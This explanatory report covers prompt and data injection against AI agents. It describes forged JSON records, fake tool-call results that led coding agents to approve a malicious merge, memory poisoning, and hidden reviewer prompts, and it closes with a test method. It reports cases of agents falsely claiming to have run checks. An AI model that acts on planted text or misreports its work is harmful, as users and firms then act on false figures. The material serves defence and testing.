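The note could also mislead the agent through data injection, which uses a forged record instead of a command. To define this attack, Choi and colleagues divide the data an agent reads into trusted and untrusted data. Trusted data comes from the tools or the agent itself, such as the sender's address that a mail service attaches to a message, or the record of which tools have run. Untrusted data is anything an outsider can influence, such as the message body. In the order file, the order number would be trusted if the firm's system assigns it, and the customer's note would be untrusted.

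Let *I* stand for the instructions from the developer and the user, *T* for the trusted data, *U* for the untrusted data and *A* for the attacker's text. The attacker can only write inside the untrusted data, and *U*‖*A* means *U* with *A* embedded in it. Instruction injection succeeds when

LLM(*I*, (*T*, *U*‖*A*)) ≈ LLM(*I*‖*A*, (*T*, *U*))

and data injection succeeds when

LLM(*I*, (*T*, *U*‖*A*)) ≈ LLM(*I*, (*T*‖*A*, *U*)).

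The sign ≈ means that the model produces almost the same output. The left-hand sides of the two equations are identical because the attacker has written only in the notes column. In the equation for instruction injection, the model responds as if the manager had typed the attacker's text, and in the equation for data injection, as if the firm's own system had produced it.

The attack depends on how the model reads punctuation. Agents often receive data in JSON, which uses quotation marks and braces to show where each field and record begins and ends. If a customer types a quotation mark in a note, the software normally puts a backslash before it, and a strict parser then treats it as part of the note. A language model isn't bound by that rule. It interprets text by its likely meaning, so it may take the quotation mark as the end of the note and read what follows as a new record.

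Forged JSON data does not have to match the real punctuation exactly. When Choi's team used curly quotation marks, dollar signs or round brackets instead, GPT-5.2 accepted the forged data in 35.8% to 43.3% of cases, compared with 41.8% for the ordinary escaped quotation mark. It mattered more whether the forged data looked complete. Across six models, a whole fake record succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time, compared with 11.8% to 20.0% for loose fake fields.

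The dangerous characters are hard to filter out because links and file paths contain them too. Removing a wide range of them from untrusted fields cut the attack's success rate on JSON to 3% or less, but it also lowered accuracy on benign JSON tasks from 81–85% to 68–72%.

| Model | Success on JSON | Success on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
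| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

The JSON column is more relevant to a sales report. The JSON tasks included finding the author of a comment and counting the events in a calendar. An attack succeeded if the model's answer contained the attacker's data. In the web page tests, the model had to give the identifier of a button, which matters mostly for agents that click on things. All six models are older than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and newer models may do better.

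### A check that never ran

Choi's team also forged the record of an agent's work. They tested three coding agents, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, on a common programming job. In this job, an outside contributor proposes a change to a project on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the developer asks the agent to review the change and merge it if it looks good.

The agent first reads the contributor's description and should then fetch the code. The attacker's description imitated the layout of the agent's tool calls, with a fake request for the code and a fake result showing a harmless edit to a password field. The model treated this as a completed step, so it never fetched the real code, which contained a malicious script. It approved the change and moved to merge it.

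By default, all three agents ask for permission before running such a command. In the Claude Code demonstration, the request described the action only as merging the proposed change, and the agent's explanation was based on the fake result. A developer could have found the problem by opening the real code, but the agent was supposed to save the developer that effort.

The same trick could work on a sales report. A forged result in a customer's note might show that the sales total had been compared with the finance system and matched. The agent could then tell the manager that it had checked the total when it had not. The paper does not test this attack, and the attacker would need to know how the agent formats its tool calls. Choi's team obtained the formats through jailbreaks, which are conversations that lead a model past its restrictions.

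The Hacker News reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack to the researchers. Choi said his team knew of no released or planned fix. The Hacker News found no public report of anyone using data injection outside research.

### Data injection against agent defences

Choi's team compared defences using AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents work with simulated email, chat, banking and travel services. They ran its 935 instruction injection attacks and added 108 data injection attacks of their own. All the tests used GPT-5.2.

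Instruction injection hardly worked. It succeeded in 0.2% of attempts against an agent with no extra defence and never in more than 0.7%. Data injection did much better:

| Defence | How it works | Data injection success |
|---|---|---|
| None added | GPT-5.2's own training only | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Scans incoming text for planted instructions | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Compares the agent's actions with the user's request | 45.4% |
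| IsolateGPT | Separates planning from carrying out the steps | 40.7% |
| Random tags | Adds an unpredictable code to each field name | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, no policy | Has a second model, without tools, read untrusted text | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks where data came from | 23.1% |
| Progent | Restricts tool calls according to a policy | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks indirect influence | 0.0% |

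Prompt Guard flagged 326 of the instruction attacks but none of the 108 forged records, which do not contain the kind of command it looks for. AlignmentCheck let 94 of the forged records through because an agent that adds up transactions is doing what the user asked, even if one transaction is fake. It referred the other 14 to a person but gave the right reason for only one.

CaMeL's strict version, which tracks where every value came from, stopped all 108 attacks, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without the defence. The normal version stopped fewer attacks, partly because a programming error removed the labels from some untrusted data.

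The gap between the two kinds of attack may be smaller in practice. AgentDojo dates from 2024, so developers have had time to train models against attacks like the 935 it contains. The forged records were new, but developers can presumably train models against them too.

### From wrong actions to wrong reports

The attacks on commercial products mostly ended in a wrong action, such as a purchase or a merge. The AgentDojo score combines wrong tool calls, changes to the simulated services and false final answers. The paper does not give a separate rate for false answers, so the 49.1% is not an estimate of how often an agent would misreport revenue.

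One result applies directly to the sales agent, which mostly adds up lists. When the team added random tags to the field names, the attacks that still worked followed a common pattern, in which the attacker added a fake item to a list that the agent processed as a whole. For example, when the agent added up a transaction history, it included a fake transaction that carried the wrong tag.

Wang and colleagues measured more directly whether attacks produced wrong figures. They counted an attack meant to mislead as successful if the agent's figure came within 10% of the attacker's target. In one illustration, a planted file contains an instruction to multiply all revenue figures by 1.5, which would raise the firm's reported revenue from €4.8 million to €7.2 million.

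In May 2026, the team tested two commercial services, Databricks Genie Code and the analysis agent in Google's BigQuery. A planted document that contradicted the database succeeded in 80% of attempts on Databricks and 84% on BigQuery. A forged policy file that looked newer or more complete than the real one succeeded in 80% and 88%, respectively. Each rate comes from only 25 attempts, and the team gave BigQuery the planted documents as plain text, which skipped the service's usual extraction step.

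False statements in description fields and analysts' notes worked less often, at 24% on Databricks and 8% on BigQuery. The team attributes the generally weak results of this method to agents not reliably reading such fields. The customer's note in the sales example has the same limitation.

Some attacks succeeded less often against better models. In DB-GPT, an open-source agent, attacks using contradictory documents succeeded 52% of the time with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 8% to 12% with Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash. Forged policy files succeeded 28% to 44% of the time across all four models. They worked most often with Sonnet 4.6, perhaps because a model that follows company policy closely is also more likely to follow a convincing forgery.

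### Workbooks, formulas and shared data

The manager keeps the downloaded workbook after the session ends and the sandbox disappears, and it may contain altered links as well as a false total. *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities*, by Park, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, demonstrates an attack on users' files inside ChatGPT's data-analysis sandbox, where internet access was blocked. Park gave the agent a prompt that made it start a background script. The script monitored the folder for Word and Excel files and replaced their links with one the attacker had chosen.

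The user would then finish editing the document and download a copy with the wrong links. The script could keep running until the session ended, possibly for several hours, so one injection could affect every document uploaded during that time.

Park's test is good evidence that a closed network does not protect the files inside a sandbox, but weaker evidence that injected text can falsify figures. Park assumed that the planted prompt had already reached the agent, and the script changed links, not amounts or formulas. A script that can rewrite a link in a workbook can presumably rewrite a number too. ChatGPT's sandbox may have changed since the test.

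An altered formula could do more lasting damage than an altered number. If the agent saves East's revenue as €0.54 million, the error affects one quarter. If it instead saves a formula that leaves out East's orders from the last month of the quarter, the formula will also leave out East's December orders when the finance team pastes the next quarter's orders into the same workbook. By then the customer's note will no longer be in the data, and the agent may not be involved.

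Another of Wang and colleagues' attacks targets shared databases. The attacker uploads a file with misleading content and asks the agent to convert it and add it to the firm's shared data. Other analysts later query that data without having seen the upload. The attack succeeded in 44% of attempts on Databricks and in 8% to 76% on the four open-source agents. The attacker needs enough access to upload a file and instruct the agent, as a disgruntled employee might have.

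### False facts in an assistant's memory

Many assistants also store facts and preferences from one conversation for use in later ones. If planted text gets into that memory, it can affect a report made from clean files. While preparing the third-quarter report, for example, an assistant might store a false rule that September orders from East never count, and then apply it when the manager asks for annual revenue.

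Microsoft (2026) found evidence that companies try to influence assistants this way. It examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and identified 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, designed to plant promotional claims in an assistant's memory. The companies put the prompts behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking a button opened the assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

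Microsoft says every case involved a real business, not hackers or scammers. Ready-made software for adding such buttons to a website was freely available. Microsoft illustrates the danger with a hypothetical finance chief whose assistant recommends a cloud provider because of a button he clicked weeks before. Microsoft did not measure how many of the 50 attempts changed an assistant's answers. It says that effectiveness varied between products and that some previously reported behaviour no longer occurred.

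Hidden text on a page could have the same effect without a button. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a scenario from the security company Forcepoint in which an assistant reads a page about travel disruption. A hidden paragraph names a firm as the official emergency booking provider. When the user's flight is cancelled a month later, the assistant recommends that firm.

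The article also reports laboratory results for MINJA, an attack that plants false memories by asking the agent ordinary questions. MINJA got its records into memory more than 95% of the time, and the full attack succeeded more than 70% of the time. The tests used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, all small or old by current standards. TechRadar adds that a later paper described the test conditions as idealised, so the rates may be lower in products people use.

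### A second agent

The firm might give the finished workbook to another agent that prepares budgets. That agent would receive the false total but probably not the customer's note, so a scanner for planted instructions would find nothing in the agent's input.

Choi's results show that a wrong value can pass between models even when the design keeps them apart. In CaMeL without policies, the main model never reads the untrusted text and instead uses values that a second model extracts from it. Forged records made the second model extract wrong values, and 25.0% of the attacks succeeded. In IsolateGPT, where a planner relies on results from separate executor agents, 40.7% succeeded. The models in these tests were part of one system, and a budget agent in another department would probably have even less information about where the figure came from.

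If East sold €0.90 million in the second quarter, the budget agent would calculate a 40% fall and might recommend a smaller sales team. The manager would then have two reports of a slump in East, both caused by the same customer's note.

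## What a false figure costs and who gains from it

A false figure causes financial loss or damages health when someone acts on it, so the size of the error is a poor guide to the harm. If the manager ignores the advice to shrink the East sales team, the false €0.54 million does little damage.

### The decision behind the figure

Suppose the firm closes any region that sells less than €0.7 million in a quarter. East sold €0.90 million and should stay open, but the agent reports €0.54 million and the firm closes it. The planted note could have taken the same €0.36 million from any other region:

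| Region that loses €0.36 million | True sales (€ million) | Reported sales (€ million) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1.20 | 0.84 | Stays open |
| South | 1.50 | 1.14 | Stays open |
| East | 0.90 | 0.54 | Closes |
| West | 1.20 | 0.84 | Stays open |

The firm's total comes to €4.44 million in all four cases, but only the error in East changes what the firm does.

Removing 501 orders instead of 900 would have been enough. At €400 each, that would bring East down to €699,600 and lower the firm's total by about 4%. An attacker who knows the closure rule can therefore do the same damage with a smaller error, which readers are less likely to question. Without knowing the rule, an attacker has to guess, and may choose a change too small to matter or large enough to look absurd.

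A wide margin above the limit protects a region from accidents better than from attacks. The firm would close East by mistake only if the region's reported sales were more than 22% too low. An accidental error could affect any region and be any size, but an attacker can choose East and make the error large enough to close it.

Some uses of a figure don't depend on a threshold. If sales staff earn a 2% commission on their region's revenue, the missing €360,000 costs them €7,200, whether it is missing from South's figure or East's. A false figure can also be too high. If East had really sold €0.60 million but the report showed €0.75 million, the firm would keep open a region it meant to close, and East's manager might welcome that.

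### A formula for the expected loss

A firm can estimate what this risk costs it, on average, each time it runs a report:

expected loss = *r* × *w* × *m* × *L*

Here *r* is the chance that the files contain injected text and the agent reads it, *w* is the chance that the text then changes the result, and *m* is the chance that nobody notices the change before acting on the result. The loss, *L*, is how much worse off the firm is than if it had acted on the true figure. *L* is zero if the true and false figures lead to the same decision.

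With invented numbers, suppose that closing East by mistake would cost the firm €600,000. The agent has a 10% chance of reading a hostile note, the note has a 5% chance of working, and the firm has a 60% chance of missing the error:

0.10 × 0.05 × 0.60 × €600,000 = €1,800

The expected loss is €1,800 per report. A check that halved the chance of missing the error would save €900 on average, so it would be worth an hour of an accountant's time. If the note took the money from South, the expected loss under the closure rule would be zero.

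Laboratory success rates for current models estimate only *w*. The other terms depend on the firm, and the terms don't vary independently. A carefully worded note is probably more likely both to work and to escape notice. Attackers also have more reason to plant text in a file used to decide on a closure than in one that nobody uses, so an average over all of a firm's files would understate the risk to its most important reports.

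### Hidden instructions in scientific manuscripts

Peer review provides some of the clearest evidence that people plant text to change an AI's output. Journals and conferences use referees' scores to decide whether to accept a manuscript, and many referees now use language models for part of this work. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in *Nature* in which more than half of researchers reported using AI tools for peer review.

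In July 2025, the news outlet Nikkei Asia reported that authors were hiding instructions to AI reviewers in manuscripts on the preprint site arXiv, using white or microscopic text. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) identifies 18 such manuscripts. Ten contained instructions to write a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The remaining three contained a detailed outline of the review, with strengths to praise and only trivial faults to mention.

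Lin found no papers with hidden instructions on four other preprint sites, but he considers his count of 18 a minimum. An author could hide the instruction in the version sent to a conference, which the public never sees, and remove it before posting the paper online.

The hidden instructions don't always work. They made no difference when Lin explicitly asked a model for negative or critical comments. But he cites an earlier experiment in which injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99.

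In a much larger test, Li and colleagues had 12 models review 898 papers from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and score each out of 10. They then repeated the reviews with a short instruction at the top of every paper asking for praise only. An altered font made the instruction look like a copyright notice to human readers, but software that extracted the text received the instruction.

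The researchers looked at papers that had scored below 8 without the instruction. They counted how many scored higher with it, and how many reached 8, which they treat as an acceptance-level score. These are the results for the papers from NeurIPS 2022:

| Model | Score rose | Score reached at least 8 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.4% | 94.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 20.2% | 8.0% |
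| GPT-5.4-mini | 22.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.4-mini gave more than a fifth of these papers a higher score, but none of them reached 8. Those increases don't help an author who needs an 8, just as the error in South didn't help someone who wanted a region closed. The model had also scored 99.7% of the NeurIPS papers below 8 to begin with, so its apparent resistance to the instruction may be partly due to harsh scoring.

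Llama 3.3 70B was too lenient. It scored only 6.7% of the NeurIPS papers below 8 before anyone tampered with them, so few authors had a reason to cheat. The harm an injection does is the difference it makes to the outcome, which is small when the reviewer already approves nearly everything, though such leniency is harmful in itself.

The results also varied with the papers and the position of the instruction. For ICLR 2025 papers, the share that GPT-4o-mini raised to a score of 8 fell to 25.8%, while Gemini 3 Flash still raised 62.6%. For ICLR 2023 papers, moving the instruction to the end increased Gemini's share to 87%. Li and colleagues measured the models' scores, not the conferences' decisions, so they didn't establish how many weak papers have been accepted because of hidden text.

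Some authors defended their hidden instructions as a trap for lazy referees who let AI do the work. Lin finds this hard to believe because a trap would not need to benefit the author. An instruction to review a different paper, for example, would expose the referee just as well.

In 2026, the organisers of ICML, another large machine-learning conference, hid prompts of their own in every submitted paper to catch referees who used AI after agreeing not to. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the organisers identified hundreds of referees this way. The conference rejected just under 500 papers, about 2% of submissions, for violating its policy on AI reviews. One critic called the method a "poor mechanism" that would not solve peer review's larger problems.

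The ICML result is useful evidence about *w* because the referees chose their own AI tools and were not taking part in an experiment. Hidden text left recognisable traces in hundreds of their reviews. That text came from the organisers and was not meant to change a score, so a self-serving instruction might have worked less often.

### Medical advice and cancer images

Medical errors show how much *L* can vary. In December 2025, *JAMA Network Open* published a simulation in which Korean researchers used prompt injection to make commercial chatbots give dangerous health advice. According to Scimex's *AI chatbot health advice is vulnerable to deliberately malicious prompts*, the attacks succeeded in 94.4% of the moderate- and high-risk cases and 91.7% of the extremely high-risk ones. In some of the extremely high-risk cases, the chatbot recommended that pregnant women take thalidomide, which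 can cause severe birth defects.

Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026) instead reports that the attacks succeeded in more than 94% of all tested interactions. Both accounts put the success rate above 90%. *Medical LLMs Exposed to Prompt Injection Risks* adds that the bad advice often continued into later turns of the conversation.

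It also describes some of the attacks as "client-side", meaning the tampering happens on the user's side of the connection, for instance in the browser. That takes more access than typing a note into an order form as a customer, so the rates may not apply to text planted in a file. However, a patient who asks a chatbot directly may have no doctor to catch the mistake, which makes *m* high.

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, planted text in the material the model was analysing. They collected images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including scans, endoscopy pictures and photographs of melanomas. They asked four models to describe each image, then added instructions to report that the organ looked healthy. In some tests, the instructions were in the image itself, in text too small or too faint for a person to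 notice easily. The team ran 594 attacks.

| Model | Cancers missed without injection | Cancers missed with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Telling the models to behave ethically helped only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cutting successful attacks from 64.8% to 27.8%. Adding a second copy of the model, told to look for malicious content and correct the first answer, did not solve the problem.

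These 2024 models missed 17% to 41% of the cancers even without an attack, so a hospital could not have relied on them. Every image also contained a cancer, so the study measured how often an injection could hide a cancer but not how often one could make a model report a cancer that wasn't there.

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) gave four models short videos of operations and asked whether there was bleeding. On ten clips with bleeding, a false caption saying there was none reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 100% to 77%. On ten clips without bleeding, a false caption saying there was some reduced its accuracy from 90% to 67%.

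Gemini's accuracy fell by 23 percentage points both on clips with bleeding and on clips without it, but the two errors would probably have different consequences in an operating theatre. A surgeon who trusted a false report of no bleeding might leave a patient bleeding, while one who trusted a false report of bleeding might only spend time looking for it. The same model can be much more resistant to one error than the other. Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 100% to 42% on the clips with bleeding and from 70% to 3% on the clips without it.

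None of these studies measured harm to patients. A doctor who looked at the image might catch the error and would then lose a few minutes.

### Who would plant the text

The best-documented attackers are people and companies with something to sell or submit. They include the authors in Lin's study and the 31 companies that Microsoft caught trying to plant promotional claims in AI assistants' memories. Those companies worked in fields such as finance, health and legal services, and one sold security products. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* found 48 web-page injections that promoted a job candidate to hiring software.

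An author who wants a higher score or an applicant who wants an interview knows which way to change the result, without knowing a firm's closure rule or seeing its report. They also take a personal risk, because the planted text is usually in a document with their name on it. According to Lin, one author planned to withdraw a manuscript after the press reports. ICLR now treats hidden instructions as research misconduct, and ICML lists prompt injection among the abuses that can lead it to reject papers.

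A bidder has a similar motive and more money at stake. A false exchange rate is also easier to explain away than a hidden instruction to praise the document. The evidence here is the planted rate in the ShiftMag test, which was a demonstration, not a real tender.

An insider is probably best placed to attack the sales report. An employee may know about the €0.7 million rule, can often see the finished workbook and can try again next quarter. Like Eve in the ConfusedPilot experiment, the employee could want a rival division to close. A manager in East could instead plant text that inflates the region's sales, to keep the division open.

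A competitor that wanted the firm to leave East could place one small order and put the injection in the note field. It would have to guess how the agent worked, and it might never learn why the region had closed. Clusmann and colleagues mention criminals, blackmailers and political actors as possible attackers on hospitals, but give no example of such an attack on a medical AI system.

### What injections on the open web try to do

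*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* gives the most detailed count of what real planted text is for. Its authors searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two other sources and confirmed 15,387 injections. They sorted them by aim, and some had more than one, so the shares in this table add up to more than 100%:

| Aim | Injections | Share of all injections | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems or spoil their output | 8,894 | 57.8% | 1,864 |
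| Stop AI systems from reusing content | 4,093 | 26.6% | 1,795 |
| Expose AI bots | 3,096 | 20.1% | 245 |
| Override instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 17.1% | 121 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 9.9% | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% | 10 |

Most of the injections are meant to change an output, but few are meant to make it wrong and believable. The largest group consists mostly of instructions to produce rubbish, such as random numbers or endless repetition, which a manager would not mistake for a sales total. Injections that promote something come closest to falsification and make up about 10% of the total. They outnumber those meant to steal data by 117 to 1. The ratio falls to about 14 to 1 when counting websites instead of injections, because one site can repeat the same text on hundreds of pages.

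In a test, 13 models had to summarise pages that contained planted text. They followed that text in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%.

Google scanned a similar archive of public web pages and found pranks, attempts to keep AI systems away and text promoting businesses. It found only a few attempts to steal data, most of them unsophisticated, but did not publish the percentage of injections in each category. It reported that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Its "malicious" category appears to cover theft and destruction, and business promotion is listed separately, so the rise may not include text that tries to bias an answer.

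Microsoft's count of promotional prompts covered only text meant to influence an assistant's memory. It would have left out ordinary attempts at theft, so it can't settle the comparison.

These figures are weak evidence about a firm's internal files. A thief who wants one company's data has little reason to publish the attack on a web page and would more likely send it by email. The two web scans also searched for familiar phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. The scans would have missed a false exchange rate or a forged returns record, so they probably undercount careful falsification too.

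### Whether a leak is worse than a false figure

If an agent ruins a workbook, the firm can restore a backup and run the report again, but that won't undo a decision already made from the false total, such as closing East and dismissing its staff. The argument for treating sandboxed work as low-risk is that the firm can recover the workbook, whereas it can't recall a customer list that an outsider has already copied. Meta's Rule of Two seems to reflect a similar view, since it describes misinformation in an agent's response as a lower-consequence outcome.

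A backup helps if the agent has damaged a file, provided someone notices the damage and knows which copy is clean. It doesn't help much with the sales report, because a restored order file would still contain the customer's note.

An incorrect file can do a lot of harm before anyone corrects it, as happened in England in 2020. Between 25 September and 2 October, a spreadsheet reached its maximum number of rows and left out 15,841 positive COVID-19 cases, about 15% to 20% of the cases in that period. This was an accident, and no data leaked. Officials discovered the error on 3 October and could still recover the missing records, but contact tracers received those cases late, which delayed warnings to people who might have caught the virus.

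In *Does Contact Tracing Work?* (2020), the economists Thiemo Fetzer and Thomas Graeber compared areas missing many cases with areas missing few. They linked the delay to more than 125,000 additional infections and over 1,500 additional deaths. Their estimate assumes that chance largely determined which areas lost the most cases. Restoring the records could not reverse the deaths, even if the true number was a tenth as high.

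Still, many decisions are reversible. A firm can lift a hiring freeze after a week, and an author whose paper loses its place to a weaker one can submit it to another conference. A multi-year contract is much harder to get out of, and a patient can't undo the effects of a drug she took while pregnant.

The harm from a leak also varies in how long it lasts. A firm can replace a stolen password in minutes, and a stolen price list loses most of its value when the prices change, but a medical history may stay sensitive for life. A leak can also harm thousands of people who never used the agent, while a false sales figure mostly harms one firm and its staff.

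Whether a false result or a data leak is worse depends on what the agent reads and what people do with its answer. An agent that adds up published statistics has nothing worth stealing, but a government could base a costly policy on a false total. An agent that sorts patients' letters by date could do far more harm by leaking them than by putting two in the wrong order.

A closed network, or a setting such as Lockdown Mode, reduces the sales agent's overall risk. But closing the network would barely reduce the expected loss of €1,800 per report, because that figure did not include theft.

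## Testing whether an agent can be made to misreport

The expected loss of €1,800 per report assumed a 5% chance that a hostile note changes the result once the agent has read it. That 5% was invented, but a firm can measure the chance for its own agent by running the agent on the same data with and without planted text and comparing its answers with the correct ones.

### Choosing the task and the places to plant text

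The test needs a task with a known correct answer. Data from a past quarter works well because the accountants have closed the books and can supply the true total for each region. An artificial file also works if its creator records the totals.

The test file should look like real work, because an agent that opens a file named "injection test" may be unusually careful with it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 models voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use.

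The tester then lists every field that an outsider, or an insider with no authority over the figures, can write to. For the sales report, the list might look like this:

| Place | Who can write there |
|---|---|
| Customer's name, address and note | Any customer |
| Emails or reviews saved in the same folder | Anyone |
| A distributor's spreadsheet, including hidden sheets and cell comments | The distributor |
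| README, column descriptions and returns records | Employees with access to the folder |
| The assistant's memory | Anyone whose text the assistant read in an earlier session |

Chu surveyed 116 papers and found no benchmark that tests attacks that persist in an agent's memory from one session to the next. A firm can run a simple version of this test by giving the assistant an injected file, starting a new session with a clean file and checking whether the injection affected the second report.

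Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *AgentDojo* that planted text worked best on GPT-4o when it was near the end of a tool's output, so a tester should try the last rows the agent prints as well as the first.

### Running clean and injected copies

The clean and injected copies should differ only in the planted text. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* used this design to study whether a seller's text could steer a personal assistant's recommendations. Each condition had the same 144 test cases, with the same users, products and product facts. Only the seller's text changed, and in the control condition it was neutral. In the sales test, the clean file should likewise have a harmless note of similar length in the same cell.

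The seller's instructions raised the share of simulated users who chose the seller's product by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in three test environments. The assistant was GPT-5, and the attack used no false product facts or extra permissions. Language models simulated all the users, so these figures don't estimate the effect on real shoppers.

The researchers kept every scheduled case in the results, including those that ended without a decision, and never reran a case to replace a failed attack. A firm should also fix the number of runs in advance. Each run should start in a fresh sandbox with the same model version, settings and request, and with empty memory unless memory is what the firm is testing. Alternating clean and injected runs is safer, because the provider might update the model partway through.

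Testing an agent 100 times with the same hostile note shows only how it responds to that note. The test should include commands, forged records and believable false values, since Choi's team found that a model can resist commands almost completely and still accept forged records about half the time.

Rewording one attack adds less variety than it seems to. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated systems that write attacks for training agents to resist them. One system succeeded 68.75% of the time during training and the other 33.39%. But the agent trained on the more successful system's attacks ended up weaker. The strongest of three unfamiliar attacks succeeded against it 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the other agent. The team attributes this partly to systems repeating one trick in different words.

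A tester should also spread some attacks over several notes. In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) split a malicious instruction into two harmless-looking fragments, buried them in long text and added a cue that led the agent to combine them. The split attacks succeeded 61.4% of the time on average across seven models. A similar automated search that kept the instruction in one piece, with no added text around it, succeeded 32.8% of the time. These attacks were designed to cause unauthorised actions rather than false figures, but a file of 12,000 customer notes has plenty of room for the same kind of fragments.

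### Scoring the figure and the files

Ordinary software should compare the results with the truth where possible. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. For the sales report, the program could sort the runs like this:

| What the agent delivers | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct figures and files | Correct |
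| East at €0.54 million, as the attacker wanted | Falsified as intended |
| Some other wrong figure | Wrong, cause unclear |
| Correct answer but a wrong workbook or chart | Wrong file |
| No figure | No answer |

Runs in which the agent gives no answer need their own category. He et al. warn that training can teach an agent to stop whenever a file looks suspicious. That prevents a false figure, but it also lets anyone who can add a suspicious note to a file block the report.

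The program has to open the saved files as well as read the agent's summary. It should check the labels and links, and paste another quarter's orders into the workbook to see whether the formulas still give correct totals. The tester should also record whether the agent warned the user and whether the planted note reached the model. If the agent never printed the note, a correct total is not evidence that the agent can resist it.

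The 10% margin for a match that Wang and colleagues used is reasonable when the attacker wants to raise reported revenue by half, but it is too wide for the sales example. The true total there is €4.80 million, only 8% above the attacker's €4.44 million, so a correct report would count as a successful attack.

### A worked example

Suppose the firm runs the agent 100 times on the clean file and 100 times on the injected one. Two clean runs and nine injected runs give a wrong figure. The agent makes some mistakes without any attack, so the firm shouldn't attribute all nine errors to the note. The note's estimated effect is to raise the error rate by 7 percentage points.

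With only 100 runs of each kind, chance could account for part of that difference. The usual approximation for its standard error is

√(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 100 + 0.09 × 0.91 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.032,

or 3.2 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 6.2 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 1 to 13 points. If the firm repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true difference.

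This is fairly weak evidence that the note has any effect. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives about a 6% chance of a gap at least this large in either direction if the note did nothing. With 400 runs of each kind and the same error rates, the interval would narrow to about 4 to 10 points.

The wrong figures themselves can be stronger evidence. Suppose seven of the nine wrong injected runs put East at exactly €0.54 million and no clean run did. An agent could drop 900 East orders by accident, but it is unlikely to do so seven times in one group and never in the other. If the injection had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1.4% of the time, according to Fisher's test.

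If the model read the note in all 100 injected runs, the 7 points are an estimate of *w*, the chance that the text changes the result. With the other numbers from the earlier example, the expected loss is €36,000 × *w*, or €2,520 per report. The interval of 1 to 13 points corresponds to a loss of €360 to €4,680, so the firm still has only a rough estimate.

Suppose a newer model has no failures in 100 injected runs. Its true failure rate could still be about 3%, because a model that fails 3% of the time has a 0.97¹⁰⁰ chance, just under 5%, of getting through 100 independent runs without a failure. This is an example of the rule of three, which puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the true rate at about 3 ÷ *n* after *n* runs with no failures. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% at that confidence level would take about 3,000 runs with no failures.

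The same rule applies to published tests in which no attack succeeded. Opus 5 with its extra protective software resisted attacks in all 129 browser scenarios, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2.3% if the scenarios were a random sample of attacks. They were not a random sample, so the estimate covers only the kinds of text tested, and real attackers may think of others.

### How benchmarks score a false figure

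A low attack success rate on a published benchmark may be weak evidence that the sales report is safe from falsification, because many benchmarks only check for a forbidden action. In AgentDojo, the attacker's goals include sending money to the attacker's account and posting a phishing link. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that software inspects the simulated services after each run, for instance to check whether an email went out. Such a check would find nothing wrong with the sales agent, which reads a file, runs a script and saves a workbook, all of which the manager asked for.

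AgentDojo has another score, "utility under attack", that could catch the error. It is the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task correctly without harmful side effects. One task asks how many appointments the user has on a certain day, and software checks whether the agent solved it. If planted text made the agent report the wrong number, it would fail the task. But it would also fail if it got distracted or refused to continue, so the score doesn't distinguish falsified answers from missing ones.

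Debenedetti and colleagues describe an attack of this kind, in which a hotel listing makes an agent always recommend that hotel without affecting anything else the agent does. AgentDojo lets testers add their own attack goals, so a firm could add one that is met when the reported total equals €4.44 million.

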